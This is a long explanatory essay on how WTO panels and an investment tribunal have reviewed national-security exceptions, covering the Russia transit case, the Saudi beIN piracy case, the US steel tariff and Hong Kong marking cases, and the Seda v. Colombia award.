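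Ukraine's complaint concerned goods that crossed Russia by road or rail to other countries. In November 2014 Russia stopped Ukraine from sending foods on the sanctions list across Russia through checkpoints in Belarus. On 1 January 2016, the day Ukraine and the European Union began to apply the trade part of their agreement, Russia closed the direct route from Ukraine to Kazakhstan. Lorries and trains now had to enter Russia from Belarus, with identification seals and registration cards. On 1 July 2016 Russia extended the detour to goods bound for Kyrgyzstan. It also banned transit to both countries for all goods that were on the sanctions list or subject to a customs duty in the Eurasian Economic Union. Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan could ask for an exemption, but Ukraine said that Russia had never granted one.

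Ukraine relied mainly on Article V of the GATT, which protects freedom of transit, and on Article X, which requires governments to publish their trade rules and administer them fairly. It also cited commitments Russia made when it joined the WTO. Russia offered no evidence or argument against these claims. Apart from some procedural objections, its only defence was that it had invoked Article XXI(b)(iii), the exception for action taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

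### Two arguments against review

In the panel's summary, Russia read the exception as "totally 'self-judging'" (paragraph 7.26). On this reading, the state that invokes the exception decides what its essential security interests are, whether an emergency exists and what to do about it. Russia argued that a trade organisation could not determine whether sovereign states were at war. It asked the panel to record only that Russia had invoked the article.

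The United States took part as a third party, meaning a WTO member that joins a dispute because of an interest in the outcome or the legal question. In its first letter, it denied that the panel had authority to review Russia's invocation. It later accepted that the panel had jurisdiction, since the WTO's members had set it up and referred Ukraine's complaint to it, but argued that the dispute was non-justiciable (7.51–7.52). In the American view, no legal criteria exist for judging what a government considers essential to its security, so even a panel with jurisdiction would have no legal basis for deciding the case.

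To answer Russia, it was enough to show that the WTO's members had given the panel power over the dispute. The United States had conceded that power, so to answer its argument the panel needed a rule it could apply. Both governments, though, relied on the words "which it considers". USTR, the office that conducts American trade disputes, argued that because paragraph (c) lacks these words, the member's own judgment controls under paragraphs (a) and (b). The contrast suggests that the drafters chose the words deliberately, but it does not show how much of paragraph (b) the words cover, a question that takes up much of the panel's reasoning.

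### What a panel decides for itself

The panel first confirmed that it could rule on its own jurisdiction, as international tribunals generally can (7.53). The WTO's dispute settlement rules provide special procedures for some agreements but none for disputes under Article XXI (7.54–7.56). Russia could therefore escape review only if the article's wording reserved the decision to Russia.

Lawyers dispute whether "which it considers" covers only necessity or also the choice of essential security interests. The panel saw a third and wider reading (7.63), in which the words also cover the list that follows, so that a state would decide for itself whether there was a war or an emergency. Russia's plea required this reading, and the panel tested it first.

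The panel accepted that the grammar could be read to let each state decide whether its own case was on the list. But the list exists to limit a state's discretion, and under that reading it would limit nothing (7.65). The listed matters are also facts that an outsider can establish, such as whether a war exists and, from the dates, whether a state acted during it (7.70–7.71).

The panel also considered the purpose of the WTO agreements, which is partly to make trading conditions secure and predictable. It refused to read Article XXI as a "potestative condition", under which a member's obligations would depend on a "mere expression of the unilateral will of that Member" (7.79). Lauterpacht had used the same civil-law idea in Norwegian Loans to argue that France's declaration was void. The panel used it to choose a reading of Article XXI that kept members' obligations binding.

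For the drafting history, the panel drew on Vandevelde's study of the American delegation's internal minutes. The GATT took its security exception from the Charter, the founding text of a planned trade organisation. In July 1947 the delegation split over how much each state should decide for itself under the exception. The War Department's representative wanted every member to have independent power to interpret it. Others feared that foreign governments would abuse such a power, and one said "it would be far better to abandon all work on the Charter" than to include it. The opponents of unlimited discretion won the vote (7.89–7.91).

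Later that month the American delegate told the other countries that an exception for any measure relating to a member's security interests "would permit anything under the sun" (7.92). An Australian delegate asked whether the security exceptions would remain subject to dispute settlement, and the American said they would (7.94). These statements support the panel but don't settle the matter, because the American also said that nobody could accuse a member acting under the exception of violating the Charter, and that an affected member could only seek "redress of some kind". That remedy is closer to Ma's proposal of compensation than to a review for good faith. But the delegate may have been speaking only of measures that really met the exception's conditions.

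In paragraph 7.101 the panel concluded that "which it considers" does not extend to the listed circumstances, so a panel decides for itself whether they exist. The panel therefore rejected Russia's plea, and the American argument to the extent that it rested on the same reading (7.103). It added in a footnote that the World Court answers legal questions whatever their political background.

### An emergency in international relations

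Panels usually ask first whether a measure breaks a rule and then whether an exception excuses it. This panel considered the exception first (7.108–7.109). It reasoned that the extent of a breach matters only if the tribunal will then ask whether a milder measure would have been enough, which this panel did not intend to do.

The panel defined an emergency in international relations as a situation of armed conflict, latent armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", or general instability engulfing or surrounding a state (7.111). Political or economic disputes, however serious, qualify only if they give rise to defence or military interests, or to interests in maintaining law and public order (7.75).

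The definition is still broad. *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a blog post published on the day the WTO released the ruling, called it "a low standard" and suggested that any US military operation then under way abroad would meet it. The condition would exclude very little for a country whose forces are in action somewhere most of the time.

Both governments were reluctant to describe the events of 2014. In its first submission, Russia mentioned only "the emergency in international relations that occurred in 2014". Ukraine complained that Russia had left it and the panel "in the dark" about which emergency this was. At the second hearing, Russia asked what it called a hypothetical question: would there be an emergency if a neighbouring country suffered unrest near the border and lost control of it, refugees crossed over, and that country and others imposed sanctions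 without United Nations approval (7.114)?

The panel asked how closely this matched reality. Russia's representative said the question was hypothetical because Russia could not disclose certain information, then pointed to a paragraph in a report Ukraine had written for a routine WTO review of its trade policy (7.115). In that paragraph Ukraine blamed its poor economic performance partly on the annexation of Crimea and "the military conflict in the east". Ukraine objected that WTO rules bar the use of such reviews in disputes. The panel allowed the reference because Russia had used it only to identify the situation it meant (7.118).

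That was enough to identify the emergency. To establish that it existed, the panel relied on two United Nations General Assembly resolutions and on the sanctions against Russia. The December 2016 resolution recognised that the situation involved armed conflict (7.122). Russia had imposed all the restrictions after the emergency began, so it had acted "in time of" one (7.124).

The panel considered it irrelevant who was responsible for the emergency (7.121). Russia could therefore rely on the crisis even though the General Assembly had condemned Russia's conduct in it. A trade panel had good reason to avoid ruling on the annexation of Crimea. But under this rule a state can create the emergency that it then invokes, and only the later steps of the test can stop it from benefiting.

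### Stating the interest

The panel then had to choose between the two narrower readings of "which it considers". It described essential security interests as those relating to "the quintessential functions of the state", namely protecting its territory and population from external threats and maintaining law and public order at home (7.130). Because threats differ between countries and change over time, the panel generally left each member to define its own interests (7.131).

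Good faith limits this freedom. The panel derived the limit from the Vienna Convention's rules on interpreting and performing treaties (7.132). Its example of bad faith was a member that tried to escape its trade commitments "simply by re-labelling trade interests" as essential security interests (7.133). A government would be doing this if it agreed to cut its tariff on sugar and some years later announced that the income of its sugar growers was an essential security interest.

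To make such relabelling easier to detect, the panel required a state to articulate its interests "sufficiently enough to demonstrate their veracity" (7.134). In a war, a government's military interests are obvious, but the further the emergency is from armed conflict or a breakdown of public order, the more specific the government has to be (7.135). A state that invokes the exception because of a diplomatic quarrel would have to explain which defence interest the quarrel threatens, and how.

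Russia never expressly said which interests it was protecting. The panel found its explanation "minimally satisfactory" despite its "allusiveness", because the emergency was close to the "hard core" of war and Russia had at least referred to the security of its border with Ukraine (7.136–7.137). It also noted that Russia had adopted the 2016 restrictions under a 2006 law. That law lets the president impose economic measures, on proposals from Russia's Security Council, when a foreign state's unfriendly act threatens national security. As with the investigating judge's document in Djibouti v. France, a record from the time of the decision made up for what the government had not explained to the other side.

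The sliding scale makes sense for the security interest itself, because a government doesn't need to explain why it cares about a border next to a war. But a war does little to show why a particular measure would help, and Russia was just as brief in explaining why its measures would.

### The plausibility test

Good faith also applies to the connection between the interest and the measure. In paragraph 7.138 the panel set "a minimum requirement of plausibility": measures must be "not implausible as measures protective of these interests". Because of the double negative, Russia did not have to show that its restrictions protected these interests, or probably would. It would have failed this test only if it was not credible that they might.

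A measure can satisfy the timing condition and still fail this test. If Russia had raised its tariff on Brazilian coffee in 2016, it would have acted during the emergency, but it would have struggled to explain how the tariff related to the situation at the Ukrainian border.

Ukraine argued that the 2016 restrictions were retaliation for its decision to integrate with the European Union. The panel accepted that they were "direct or immediate responses" to the trade agreement with the Union but called this only part of the background (7.141). The panel reasoned that Ukraine's choice of the European Union, the deterioration of its relations with Russia and the sanctions were all connected, so a response to the agreement was also connected with the emergency (7.142). The 2014 bans stopped traders from evading Russia's import bans, which Russia had adopted in response to sanctions that other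 countries imposed because of the emergency (7.143). All the restrictions affected traffic from Ukraine, particularly across the shared border (7.144). The panel concluded that the restrictions were not so remote from or unrelated to the emergency that Russia's security purpose was implausible (7.145).

The panel left the last question, whether the measures were necessary, entirely to Russia (7.146), so the exception covered all of them. The exception decided the outcome, because the panel also found that in normal times Ukraine would have made a prima facie case that the restrictions violated freedom of transit (8.2).

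The test that the panel announced differs slightly from the one it applied. The panel compares a measure with a security interest in paragraph 7.138, but with the emergency in paragraphs 7.139 and 7.145. The second test is much easier to pass, since almost anything one hostile neighbour does to another is related to their hostility. To apply the first, the panel would have had to say what Russia was trying to protect and how a detour through Belarus might protect it. Russia in effect benefited from being vague, because its vagueness made the first test difficult to apply.

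### Whether the test is too weak

*Separating the Political from the Economic* (Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen, 2021) calls the panel's assessment of plausibility "circular" and argues that even a basic look at trade data would have exposed economic motives.

The best evidence against a security rationale is the list of goods that Russia banned in July 2016. The ban depended on whether a product attracted a customs duty, not on whether it was dangerous. Railway passenger coaches with a top operating speed between 140 and 250 kilometres an hour carried a 10% duty, so Russia banned them. Faster coaches were duty-free and could still cross. Large steel pipes, Ukraine's biggest export to Kazakhstan in 2013 at $383 million, fell into five tariff categories, four subject to duty and one exempt. It is hard to think of a security reason for distinguishing between such similar products.

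They also ask why Russia allowed any traffic at all if goods from Ukraine were a threat. Sending the goods through Belarus added about 600 kilometres to the journey from Kyiv to Astana but did not keep them out of Russia. They suggest that better facilities or tighter security at the Belarusian crossings might explain the choice, but Russia never offered that explanation and the panel did not ask for one.

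Their trade figures are weaker evidence. Ukrainian exports to Kazakhstan fell by 44% in 2016, from $713 million to $400 million, and exports to Kyrgyzstan fell by 47%. In 2017 Ukraine's exports began to recover in its other main markets but not in these two. This suggests that the restrictions did damage, but a genuine security measure can do damage too. Exports to Kazakhstan had also halved in 2014, before most of the restrictions existed.

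Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen offer one reply to their own criticism when they accept that, on a legal reading, the ruling fits the design of Article XXI. A panel that examined the choice of products one by one would be close to judging whether the measures were necessary, a judgment the text leaves to the state.

The tariff evidence also proves less than they suggest. It is strong evidence that Russia did not regard the banned coaches as dangerous, but weaker evidence against the explanation that Russia was putting economic pressure on an adversary. By their own account, a ban on dutiable goods hit most of Ukraine's transit trade at little cost to Russia. Governments routinely use sanctions this way during conflicts. If economic pressure counts as protecting security, the restrictions easily pass the plausibility test. If it does not, many Western sanctions might have trouble passing it.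 The panel did not say which view it took.

The objection about evidence is harder to answer. Russia claimed that Article XXI(a), which lets a state withhold information, excused it from explaining further, and the panel never ruled on this claim. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* notes that no panel has explicitly defined how a member's right to withhold information affects the review of its security measures. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen suggest that pressing Russia might have driven it out of the proceedings. That may explain the panel's caution, but it does not justify a rule under which the party that says least is safest. The panel could have used its power to request information. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen also cite Michael Hahn, who suggested in 1991 that a state that refuses to give a panel the facts could lose the exception.

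Even a weak test can exclude some claims. The blog post called the plausibility standard "a pretty loose one" but still predicted that the United States would find it very difficult to connect its tariffs on imported steel with the security interests raised by its military operations.

### Whether the test is too intrusive

The United States objects that if "which it considers" gives the decision to the state, a panel that judges the state's explanation takes part of that decision away. Article XXI does not contain the words "articulate" or "plausible".

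The panel had a good answer on the objective conditions, because the article does contain a legal criterion that a tribunal can apply, "in time of war". Its answer on articulation and plausibility is less secure, because both requirements come from the general duty of good faith. Ukraine pointed to an earlier WTO arbitration that had reviewed a party's judgment under the words "if that party considers". The panel distinguished that case because the provision there expressly required the party to apply certain principles, and it found no comparable obligation in Article XXI (7.147). For that reason, it left the judgment of necessity to the state. A critic can fairly ask why it did not, for the same reason, also leave the state to choose its interests and judge how a measure serves them.

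One could reply that good faith binds states even if the clause doesn't mention it, but that would also support reviewing necessity, as the European Union argued in this case. The panel's line is easier to defend as a compromise. A reviewer can reject an invented interest or an absurd connection without knowing much about a country's defences. To judge necessity, it would have to compare the measure with alternatives that only the government may be able to assess.

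*Security Exception in WTO Law* argues that members should work together on the strains in the trading system instead of forcing a panel to decide whether the exception is self-judging. During the case, Japan similarly urged the parties to seek a settlement. Cooperation would spare the WTO a confrontation with powerful members, but it does little to help a country whose neighbour refuses to negotiate.

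### How the parties and other members received it

The WTO's members adopted the report on 26 April 2019, three weeks after its publication. A case note, *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, points out that a finding of no violation is unusual in a WTO dispute. According to Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen, Ukraine protested at the adoption meeting that the panel had carried Russia's burden of proof and "made the case for the respondent". The complaint has some force because Ukraine, not Russia, had put the General Assembly resolutions before the panel, and the panel refused Ukraine's request to record that Russia had never relied on them.

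According to the WTO report, most of the third parties that argued the case accepted that a panel could review an invocation of Article XXI, but they disagreed about how closely. Canada thought that the state should judge even whether an emergency exists, but should offer some support for its good-faith belief. Singapore wanted a panel to ask only whether the measure was capricious. Australia wanted a "sufficient nexus" between the measure and the interest, and Brazil a "plausible link". The European Union would also have asked whether the state could plausibly consider its measure necessary. Moldova wanted the fullest review, in which a panel would weigh the importance of the interest against the restriction on trade and look for less harmful alternatives.

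The ruling falls near the middle of this range. It is stricter about whether an emergency existed than Canada and Singapore wanted, and more lenient about necessity than the European Union and Moldova wanted. Ukraine had used the word "plausibly", but in relation to necessity, which the panel declined to review.

The United States did not change its position that Article XXI(b) is wholly self-judging. According to *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, an analysis by the law firm Akin Gump, the United States "stands largely alone" in this view and made the issue a sticking point in negotiations on reforming WTO dispute settlement.

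### The test as a procedure

The panel wrote its test for one paragraph of one treaty. The version below replaces "member" with "party" and "panel" with "reviewer" so that readers can try it on other commitments. No court has adapted the test this way. A party that fails any of steps 2 to 5 loses the exception, and the reviewer must then decide whether the party breached the underlying obligation.

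1. Check that the reviewer has authority over the dispute and that nothing in the exception removes it.
2. Decide afresh whether the circumstances that the exception requires existed, and whether the party acted while they lasted. It does not matter who caused them.
3. Ask whether the interest is of the kind that the exception protects. The party has wide freedom to define it, but may not relabel an interest that its commitment was meant to restrict.
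4. Ask whether the party has stated the interest clearly enough to show that it is real. Require more detail the further the situation is from the exception's core case.
5. Ask whether the conduct is so remote from the stated interest that it is implausible as a way of protecting it. Compare the conduct with the interest itself, and not only with the surrounding crisis.
6. If the party has passed every step so far, accept its judgment that the conduct was necessary, even if a milder course might have worked.

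## Rulings against Saudi Arabia and the United States

Russia passed the plausibility test in 2019 while explaining very little, which left it unclear whether any government could fail it. In June 2020 Saudi Arabia failed it for one of two measures. The United States lost a group of cases in December 2022 on whether an emergency in international relations existed, a question that comes before the plausibility test.

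### The piracy of beIN

On 5 June 2017 Saudi Arabia cut diplomatic, consular and economic ties with Qatar. It also closed the border and expelled Qatari nationals. It accused Qatar of supporting terrorism, which Qatar denied. The dispute affected companies including beIN, a Qatari broadcaster that held the Middle Eastern rights to Premier League and FIFA football, as Egypt Independent reported.

That August a new broadcaster called beoutQ (short for "be out Qatar") began copying beIN's sports channels and replacing beIN's logo with its own. The WTO panel report *Saudi Arabia* (2020) gives Qatar's account of the operation, which nobody appears to have contested. beoutQ started online and then sold set-top boxes in Saudi shops for about $100. The boxes received ten pirated channels by satellite and came with apps offering thousands of pirated films. beoutQ also sold advertising, including a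 Premier League package priced at about $667,000.

beIN could not find a Saudi law firm to take its case. On 6 June 2017 Saudi news outlets had announced "anti-sympathy measures", which, according to Qatar, exposed lawyers to legal jeopardy if they helped Qatar or its nationals. UEFA, the BBC's production company and others sent the Saudi authorities evidence against beoutQ, but the authorities did not prosecute.

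Qatar complained under the TRIPS Agreement, the WTO's treaty on intellectual property. The panel found that Saudi Arabia had breached the agreement by preventing beIN from hiring lawyers to enforce its rights in civil proceedings, and by failing to apply criminal procedures to beoutQ, although the evidence indicated that people under Saudi jurisdiction ran it. The panel made these findings before considering the security exception, whereas the panel in Russia's case had started with the exception.

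### The defence

Article 73(b)(iii) of the TRIPS Agreement has the same wording as Article XXI(b)(iii) of the GATT. Saudi Arabia invoked the TRIPS provision, asked the panel to go no further, and refused to deal with Qatar even in the proceedings. The panel held that it had no discretion to decline the case. But Saudi Arabia accepted the approach taken in Russia's case and told the panel it had "no problem with the good faith test".

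The panel found an emergency in international relations. It agreed that cutting all ties could be "the ultimate State expression" of one, and it treated the accusations of terrorism as further evidence of a crisis without deciding whether they were true. Qatar and Japan objected that a government could create an emergency by cutting ties and then use the emergency to justify cutting them. The panel did not have to answer this objection, because Qatar was challenging the treatment of beIN and beoutQ, not the break in relations.

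Saudi Arabia had told the panel that it was not claiming that the measures Qatar challenged were necessary for its security, except perhaps its travel restrictions. Qatar called this a concession. The panel read the statement more favorably to Saudi Arabia, because Saudi Arabia had invoked the exception for the whole dispute and could hardly have claimed that particular measures were necessary while denying that some of them existed.

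The United Arab Emirates, a third party, argued that the panel should judge the break with Qatar as a single action and not "parse out" its parts. The European Union replied that this would let concrete measures escape scrutiny behind a "nebulous" overall action. The panel tested the two measures separately, and the outcome depended on this. If a general policy could justify everything done under it, a government with one plausible security policy would have a defence for almost anything it did at the same time.

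Saudi Arabia easily met the requirement to state its interest by saying that it was protecting itself "from the dangers of terrorism and extremism", which was clearer than anything Russia had said. The panel called the requirement "not a particularly onerous one", because its main purpose is to let the panel compare the measure with the stated interest.

### Why one measure passed and the other failed

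The panel identified a policy that connected the security interest with the measures. Saudi Arabia sought to protect itself from terrorism and extremism partly by ending all contact between its people and institutions and those of Qatar. It had already banned Qataris from entering the country. A government with that policy might well stop its law firms from representing a Qatari company, so the panel found the measure "not implausible". Qatar had itself supported this link by telling the panel that the pressure on lawyers was a natural application of the anti-sympathy measures and that these worked together with the travel restrictions.

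The panel concluded that the refusal to prosecute beoutQ, by contrast, had no relationship to the policy of ending contact and was too remote from the emergency to be plausible as a security measure. Saudi prosecutors could have charged the pirate broadcaster without dealing with beIN or any other Qatari, especially as European football bodies had already supplied evidence. The piracy also harmed rights holders from countries that had no part in the quarrel. Brazil said it did not see how letting a copyright pirate operate could benefit any country's security. Neither party had linked the failure to prosecute to the measures of 5 June.

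Qatar alleged that Saudi Arabia's real reason for leaving beoutQ alone was to build up its own media industry. The panel did not have to decide whether that was true, because it only had to compare Saudi Arabia's conduct with the reason it gave.

The test was still lenient, because the panel never asked whether keeping lawyers away from a sports broadcaster would help reduce terrorism. It accepted the policy of ending contact as a means of protection and then checked whether each measure fitted the policy. A broader policy might have covered the piracy too. If Saudi Arabia had said it wanted to weaken Qatari companies, letting beoutQ take beIN's customers would have fitted that aim, but Saudi Arabia would still have had to explain the harm to other countries' companies. It would also have had to admit that it was tolerating the piracy on purpose. *The National Security Exception at the WTO*,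 by Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis, attributes the failure largely to how Saudi Arabia argued its case.

No court has applied this reasoning to AI developers, but one can imagine a parallel. If a developer withheld the details of a dangerous-capability test on the grounds that publishing them would help attackers, its reason would plausibly explain its conduct. The same reason would not plausibly explain skipping the test, since the developer could run it without publishing anything.

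### American tariffs on steel and aluminium

In January 2018 the US Department of Commerce reported that imports of steel and aluminium threatened national security. It defined national security to include the "general security and welfare of certain industries", as well as the needs of the armed forces. American steelmakers were using less than 75% of their capacity and aluminium producers less than 45%, and the administration wanted to raise both above 80%. President Trump imposed additional duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, with exemptions for some countries, and later raised the duty on Turkish steel to 50%.

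China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey brought separate cases, but the same three panellists heard all four and issued nearly identical reports on 9 December 2022. In the Chinese case, the WTO (2022) panel found that the duties exceeded the limits the United States had agreed to, and that the exemptions favoured some countries over others.

The United States again argued that Article XXI(b) is entirely self-judging. It claimed to have met its burden of proof by telling the panel that it had made the necessary determination. At first it would not say which of the listed circumstances it was relying on, but it later said that the public information fitted "most naturally" under emergencies in international relations. In the Norwegian case, USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* argued that the words "taken in time of" describe when a state acts and do not limit the security interests it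 may protect.

As a fallback, the United States pointed to a worldwide surplus of steelmaking capacity, led by China. It argued that attempts to coordinate a solution had failed and that its own industry might suffer damage that would be hard to reverse. The panel said that an emergency must be comparable to war in its impact on international relations. The evidence about the condition of American steel mills concerned a domestic situation, and the evidence about the global surplus, though it involved other countries, did not show a crisis of that gravity. The evidence about the surplus included a 2018 G7 communiqué and a statement from an OECD meeting. Both called for more cooperation on the problem, which does little to suggest that relations were breaking down.

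The tariffs look much like the relabelling of trade interests that the panel in Russia's case had warned about, because the Commerce Department had counted the welfare of industries as national security. But the steel panel never considered whether the United States was relabelling its interests. The defence failed because there was no emergency, so the panel had no need to examine the stated interest, its link to the tariffs or the government's good faith.

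### Origin marks on Hong Kong goods

On 14 July 2020 President Trump determined that Hong Kong was no longer autonomous enough to justify treating it differently from the rest of China. US customs then required goods made in Hong Kong to carry the mark "China", and from 10 November it no longer accepted even "Hong Kong, China". Hong Kong, a WTO member in its own right, pointed out that US customs still treated the goods as coming from Hong Kong when it calculated duties.

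In a report of 21 December 2022, the panel found that the rule discriminated against Hong Kong's products (WTO, 2022). The United States relied only on Article XXI, arguing that WTO members had never agreed to legal review of their right to protect their security (USTR, *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America*, 2022). The panel disagreed, holding that Article XXI(b) is only partly self-judging and that a panel may review the listed circumstances.

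To define an emergency, the panel compared the English text with the equally authoritative French and Spanish texts, which refer to grave international tension. It concluded that an emergency is a situation "of the utmost gravity", in effect "a breakdown or near-breakdown" in relations between states. The WTO report describes a scale from friendly relations to a complete breakdown. Most political disputes, including quite serious ones, are too far from a breakdown to count as emergencies.

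This definition is stricter than the one in Russia's case, which also covered "heightened tension or crisis", but looser in that the panel did not require an emergency to involve defence or military interests. The panel thought the facts of the Russian and Saudi cases would meet its definition.

The United States argued that China's actions, including its national security law of June 2020, had eroded freedom and democracy in Hong Kong. The panel considered only how those events affected international relations and declined to judge the events themselves. Canada said it shared the American concerns, and the European Union saw significant signs of an emergency. But the United States had taken measures only on particular aspects of its relations with Hong Kong, and the panel found no evidence that the United States or other countries had taken measures against China itself. The panel rejected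 the defence because relations had not come close to breaking down.

This panel also stopped at the objective condition. It reasoned that the listed circumstances limit when a state may act at all, so a panel should turn to the self-judging words only if one of those circumstances exists. The panels decided all five American cases without finding that the United States had acted dishonestly or given an implausible reason. The cases therefore give little evidence of how a panel reviewing for good faith would treat a tariff meant to protect an industry.

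### Appeals that nobody can hear

A panel report takes effect only when the WTO's members adopt it, and they cannot adopt it while an appeal is pending. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear a case since December 2019 because the United States blocked appointments to it. According to *Appeals After the Appellate Body*, this helps a losing government because WTO remedies apply only to the future, and members can authorise them only once the appeals process is complete. A government that appeals to a tribunal that cannot sit, which trade lawyers call appealing "into the void", therefore avoids both the ruling and the remedy.

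Saudi Arabia appealed on 28 July 2020. *Ad Hoc Appeal Arbitration under DSU Article 25* (2020) quotes a communication in which Qatar proposed that arbitrators hear the appeal instead. Nineteen WTO members had agreed that April to use such arbitration among themselves, but a government outside the arrangement is free to refuse it.

The two countries eventually settled the matter politically. The ruling may have strengthened Qatar's position in the negotiations, but Saudi Arabia first responded to it by permanently banning beIN, according to Voice of the Cape's *Qatar, Saudi Arabia withdraw WTO legal disputes amid regional reconciliation*. Saudi Arabia lifted the ban in October 2021, after Gulf leaders reached an agreement at Al-Ula that January. It then withdrew its appeal, and in April 2022 Qatar ended the dispute and agreed not to seek adoption of the report, as the WTO's *Annual Report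 2023* (2023) records.

The United States rejected the rulings against it. FXEmpire's *WTO finds U.S. metals import tariffs imposed by Trump were not justified* quotes the US Trade Representative's office as saying it did not intend to remove the duties as a result of the disputes. Semafor's *WTO rules US can't say Hong Kong products are made in China* reports that the office also refused to withdraw the marking rule and said it would not "cede" its judgment on essential security to the WTO. The United States appealed the Hong Kong report on 30 January 2023. India, which had brought its own case against the metal tariffs, settled with the United States in July 2023, before the panel made any findings.

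The table sets out the rulings from 2019 to 2022 on whether a government had met the conditions of the security exception.

| Ruling | Who invoked the exception | Deciding step | Who won | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia – Traffic in Transit (2019) | Russia | Plausibility: passed | Russia | Members adopted the report in April 2019 |
| Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights (2020), access to lawyers | Saudi Arabia | Plausibility: passed | Saudi Arabia | Appeal, then political settlement; report never adopted |
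| Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights (2020), failure to prosecute beoutQ | Saudi Arabia | Plausibility: failed | Qatar | Same appeal and settlement |
| US – Steel and Aluminium Products (2022, four reports) | United States | No emergency | China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey | United States refused to remove the duties |
| US – Origin Marking (2022) | United States | No emergency | Hong Kong | United States appealed and kept the rule |

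A later WTO report, *China* (2023), also discussed Article XXI but did not test an invocation of it. The case concerned the duties that China had imposed on American goods in response to the metal tariffs. The panel had to classify those tariffs, and it found that the United States had imposed them "pursuant to" Article XXI. The steel panel had already found the same and concluded that the WTO's separate rules on safeguards, which are temporary barriers against a surge of imports, did not apply. The invocation therefore changed which rules governed the tariffs, even though the United States failed to meet the conditions of Article XXI. Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis find this hard to defend, since nearly the same evidence was enough to classify the tariffs as security measures but not to justify them.

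### When a state acts and what it does

They mainly criticize panels for concentrating on when a state acts and neglecting what it does. They argue that the panels in the American cases never found out what the United States was trying to protect, and so could not tell whether a tariff or a label was a sensible way to protect it. They acknowledge that the Saudi panel paid some attention to how a measure served its aim.

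Part of the objection is that if only a near-breakdown in relations counts as an emergency, a government that responds to a threat with one limited measure may lose because its response was limited, whereas Saudi Arabia met the condition after cutting every tie. The American ambassador to the WTO complained in January 2023 that a state should not have to sever relations before it can take other action. Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis go further and read the Hong Kong report as requiring a state to cut all relations. The panel's wording is less absolute. It refers to a near-breakdown, accepts that a crisis between other countries can qualify, and leaves each case to its facts. But the test still gives a state a reason to cut more ties than it otherwise would, which is an odd incentive for a trade treaty to create.

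A government may also know of an emergency that it cannot reveal, and a panel that relies on public signs of a crisis could miss it. For example, Iran's nuclear plans may not have been widely known before the story broke of Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges.

They compare a tariff with a subsidy to show why the aim matters. Suppose domestic steelmakers produce *p*/2 at price *p* and buyers want *a* − *p*/2, where *a* reflects the size of the market. At a world price *w*, the country imports *a* − *w*. A tariff *t* raises the domestic price for both steelmakers and buyers, so imports fall to *a* − *w* − *t*. A production subsidy *s* raises only what steelmakers receive, and buyers purchase as much as before, so imports fall to *a* − *w* − *s*/2. The subsidy must be twice the tariff to reduce imports by the same amount.

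If a government mainly wants to depend less on foreign steel, a tariff is therefore the cheaper tool for the country as a whole. If it wants domestic mills to produce more, a subsidy is better, because it can raise output as much as a tariff without making steel more expensive for buyers. The target of using 80% of capacity suggests that the United States wanted more production, while the Commerce Department's complaints about imports suggest that it wanted less dependence on foreign steel. A panel that had pressed the United States to choose between these aims would have learned something about its reasons for the tariff.

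It is less clear that this would have changed the result. Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis propose requiring a rational connection between a measure and its aim, meaning that the measure must contribute, perhaps significantly, to achieving the aim. Tariffs raise domestic output and reduce imports, so the metal duties would probably have passed under either aim, even if a subsidy would have worked better. A panel that rejected them because a better tool existed would be deciding what was necessary, which Article XXI leaves to the state. The rational-connection test might therefore have helped the United States if a panel had used it instead of the strict reading of "emergency".

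The United States insisted that the panels had no power to review its decision and explained its security interests only briefly, which left them little to assess. Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis suggest that if it had dropped the argument that Article XXI is self-judging, the steel panel might have been freer to consider the purpose of the tariffs.

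## Treaty clauses and proposals that exclude review

A government that objects to good-faith review can argue against it in each case, as the United States has done at the WTO, or it can change the treaty text that tribunals apply. Since 2005 some governments, led by the United States and India, have signed treaties that try to exclude review by adding to the usual self-judging words an instruction that a tribunal must accept the state's invocation of the clause. In 2024 an investment tribunal ruled on such a clause for the first time and still checked the state's good faith.

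### The American footnote and the Indian annexes

The 2006 trade agreement between Peru and the United States lets each party take measures "that it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. A footnote adds that if a party invokes this article in an arbitration, "the tribunal or panel hearing the matter shall find that the exception applies". US agreements with Colombia, Panama and Korea contain similar text, as does Korea's 2014 agreement with Australia. Unlike Article XXI of the GATT, the clause in the Peru agreement has no list of wars and emergencies, so it lacks the objective condition on which the United States lost at the WTO in 2022.

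India has excluded review more directly. Letters attached to its 2005 agreement with Singapore make a party's security decision "non-justiciable" and add that no arbitral tribunal may "review the merits of any such decision", even to assess damages. A tribunal could still say that checking for good faith is not a review of the merits. The annex to India's 2018 investment treaty with Belarus closes this small gap by barring review of "any such decision", without mentioning merits. It also covers the decision to invoke the exception, whether the state makes it before or after an arbitration begins.

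### Seda v. Colombia

Angel Seda, an American developer, and his partners planned a luxury hotel and apartments on a plot near Medellín. A convicted drug trafficker had owned the land through a company until September 2004. Over the next three years it went through at least ten transactions involving eight owners. In 2014 it became part of an investigation into properties linked to a member of the Oficina de Envigado, a criminal organisation, and in 2016 prosecutors seized it under a proceeds-of-crime law. The investors said they had bought in good faith, after a title study and a certificate from the Attorney General's office. They claimed more than $255 million under the trade agreement between Colombia and the United States, which contains the "shall find" footnote.

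Colombia first invoked essential security in February 2022, in its last written submission before the hearing. In *Angel Samuel Seda and others v. Republic of Colombia* (2024), a tribunal at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment arbitration, accepted the defence and dismissed every claim. All three arbitrators signed the award and none attached a dissent. *Major Victory*, a statement by Gaillard Banifatemi Shelbaya Disputes, the law firm that represented Colombia, also describes the decision as unanimous.

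Colombia won on the facts but lost its main legal argument, which was that the clause was non-justiciable and the tribunal had to dismiss the case as soon as Colombia invoked it. The footnote did not use the word "non-justiciable", and the tribunal pointed out that Colombia had signed a declaration with India that did, so Colombia evidently knew how to exclude review. The footnote also required a tribunal to "find" something, which the tribunal took to mean that the exception did not apply automatically. The tribunal accepted that states could exclude review altogether, but only "explicitly and unambiguously".

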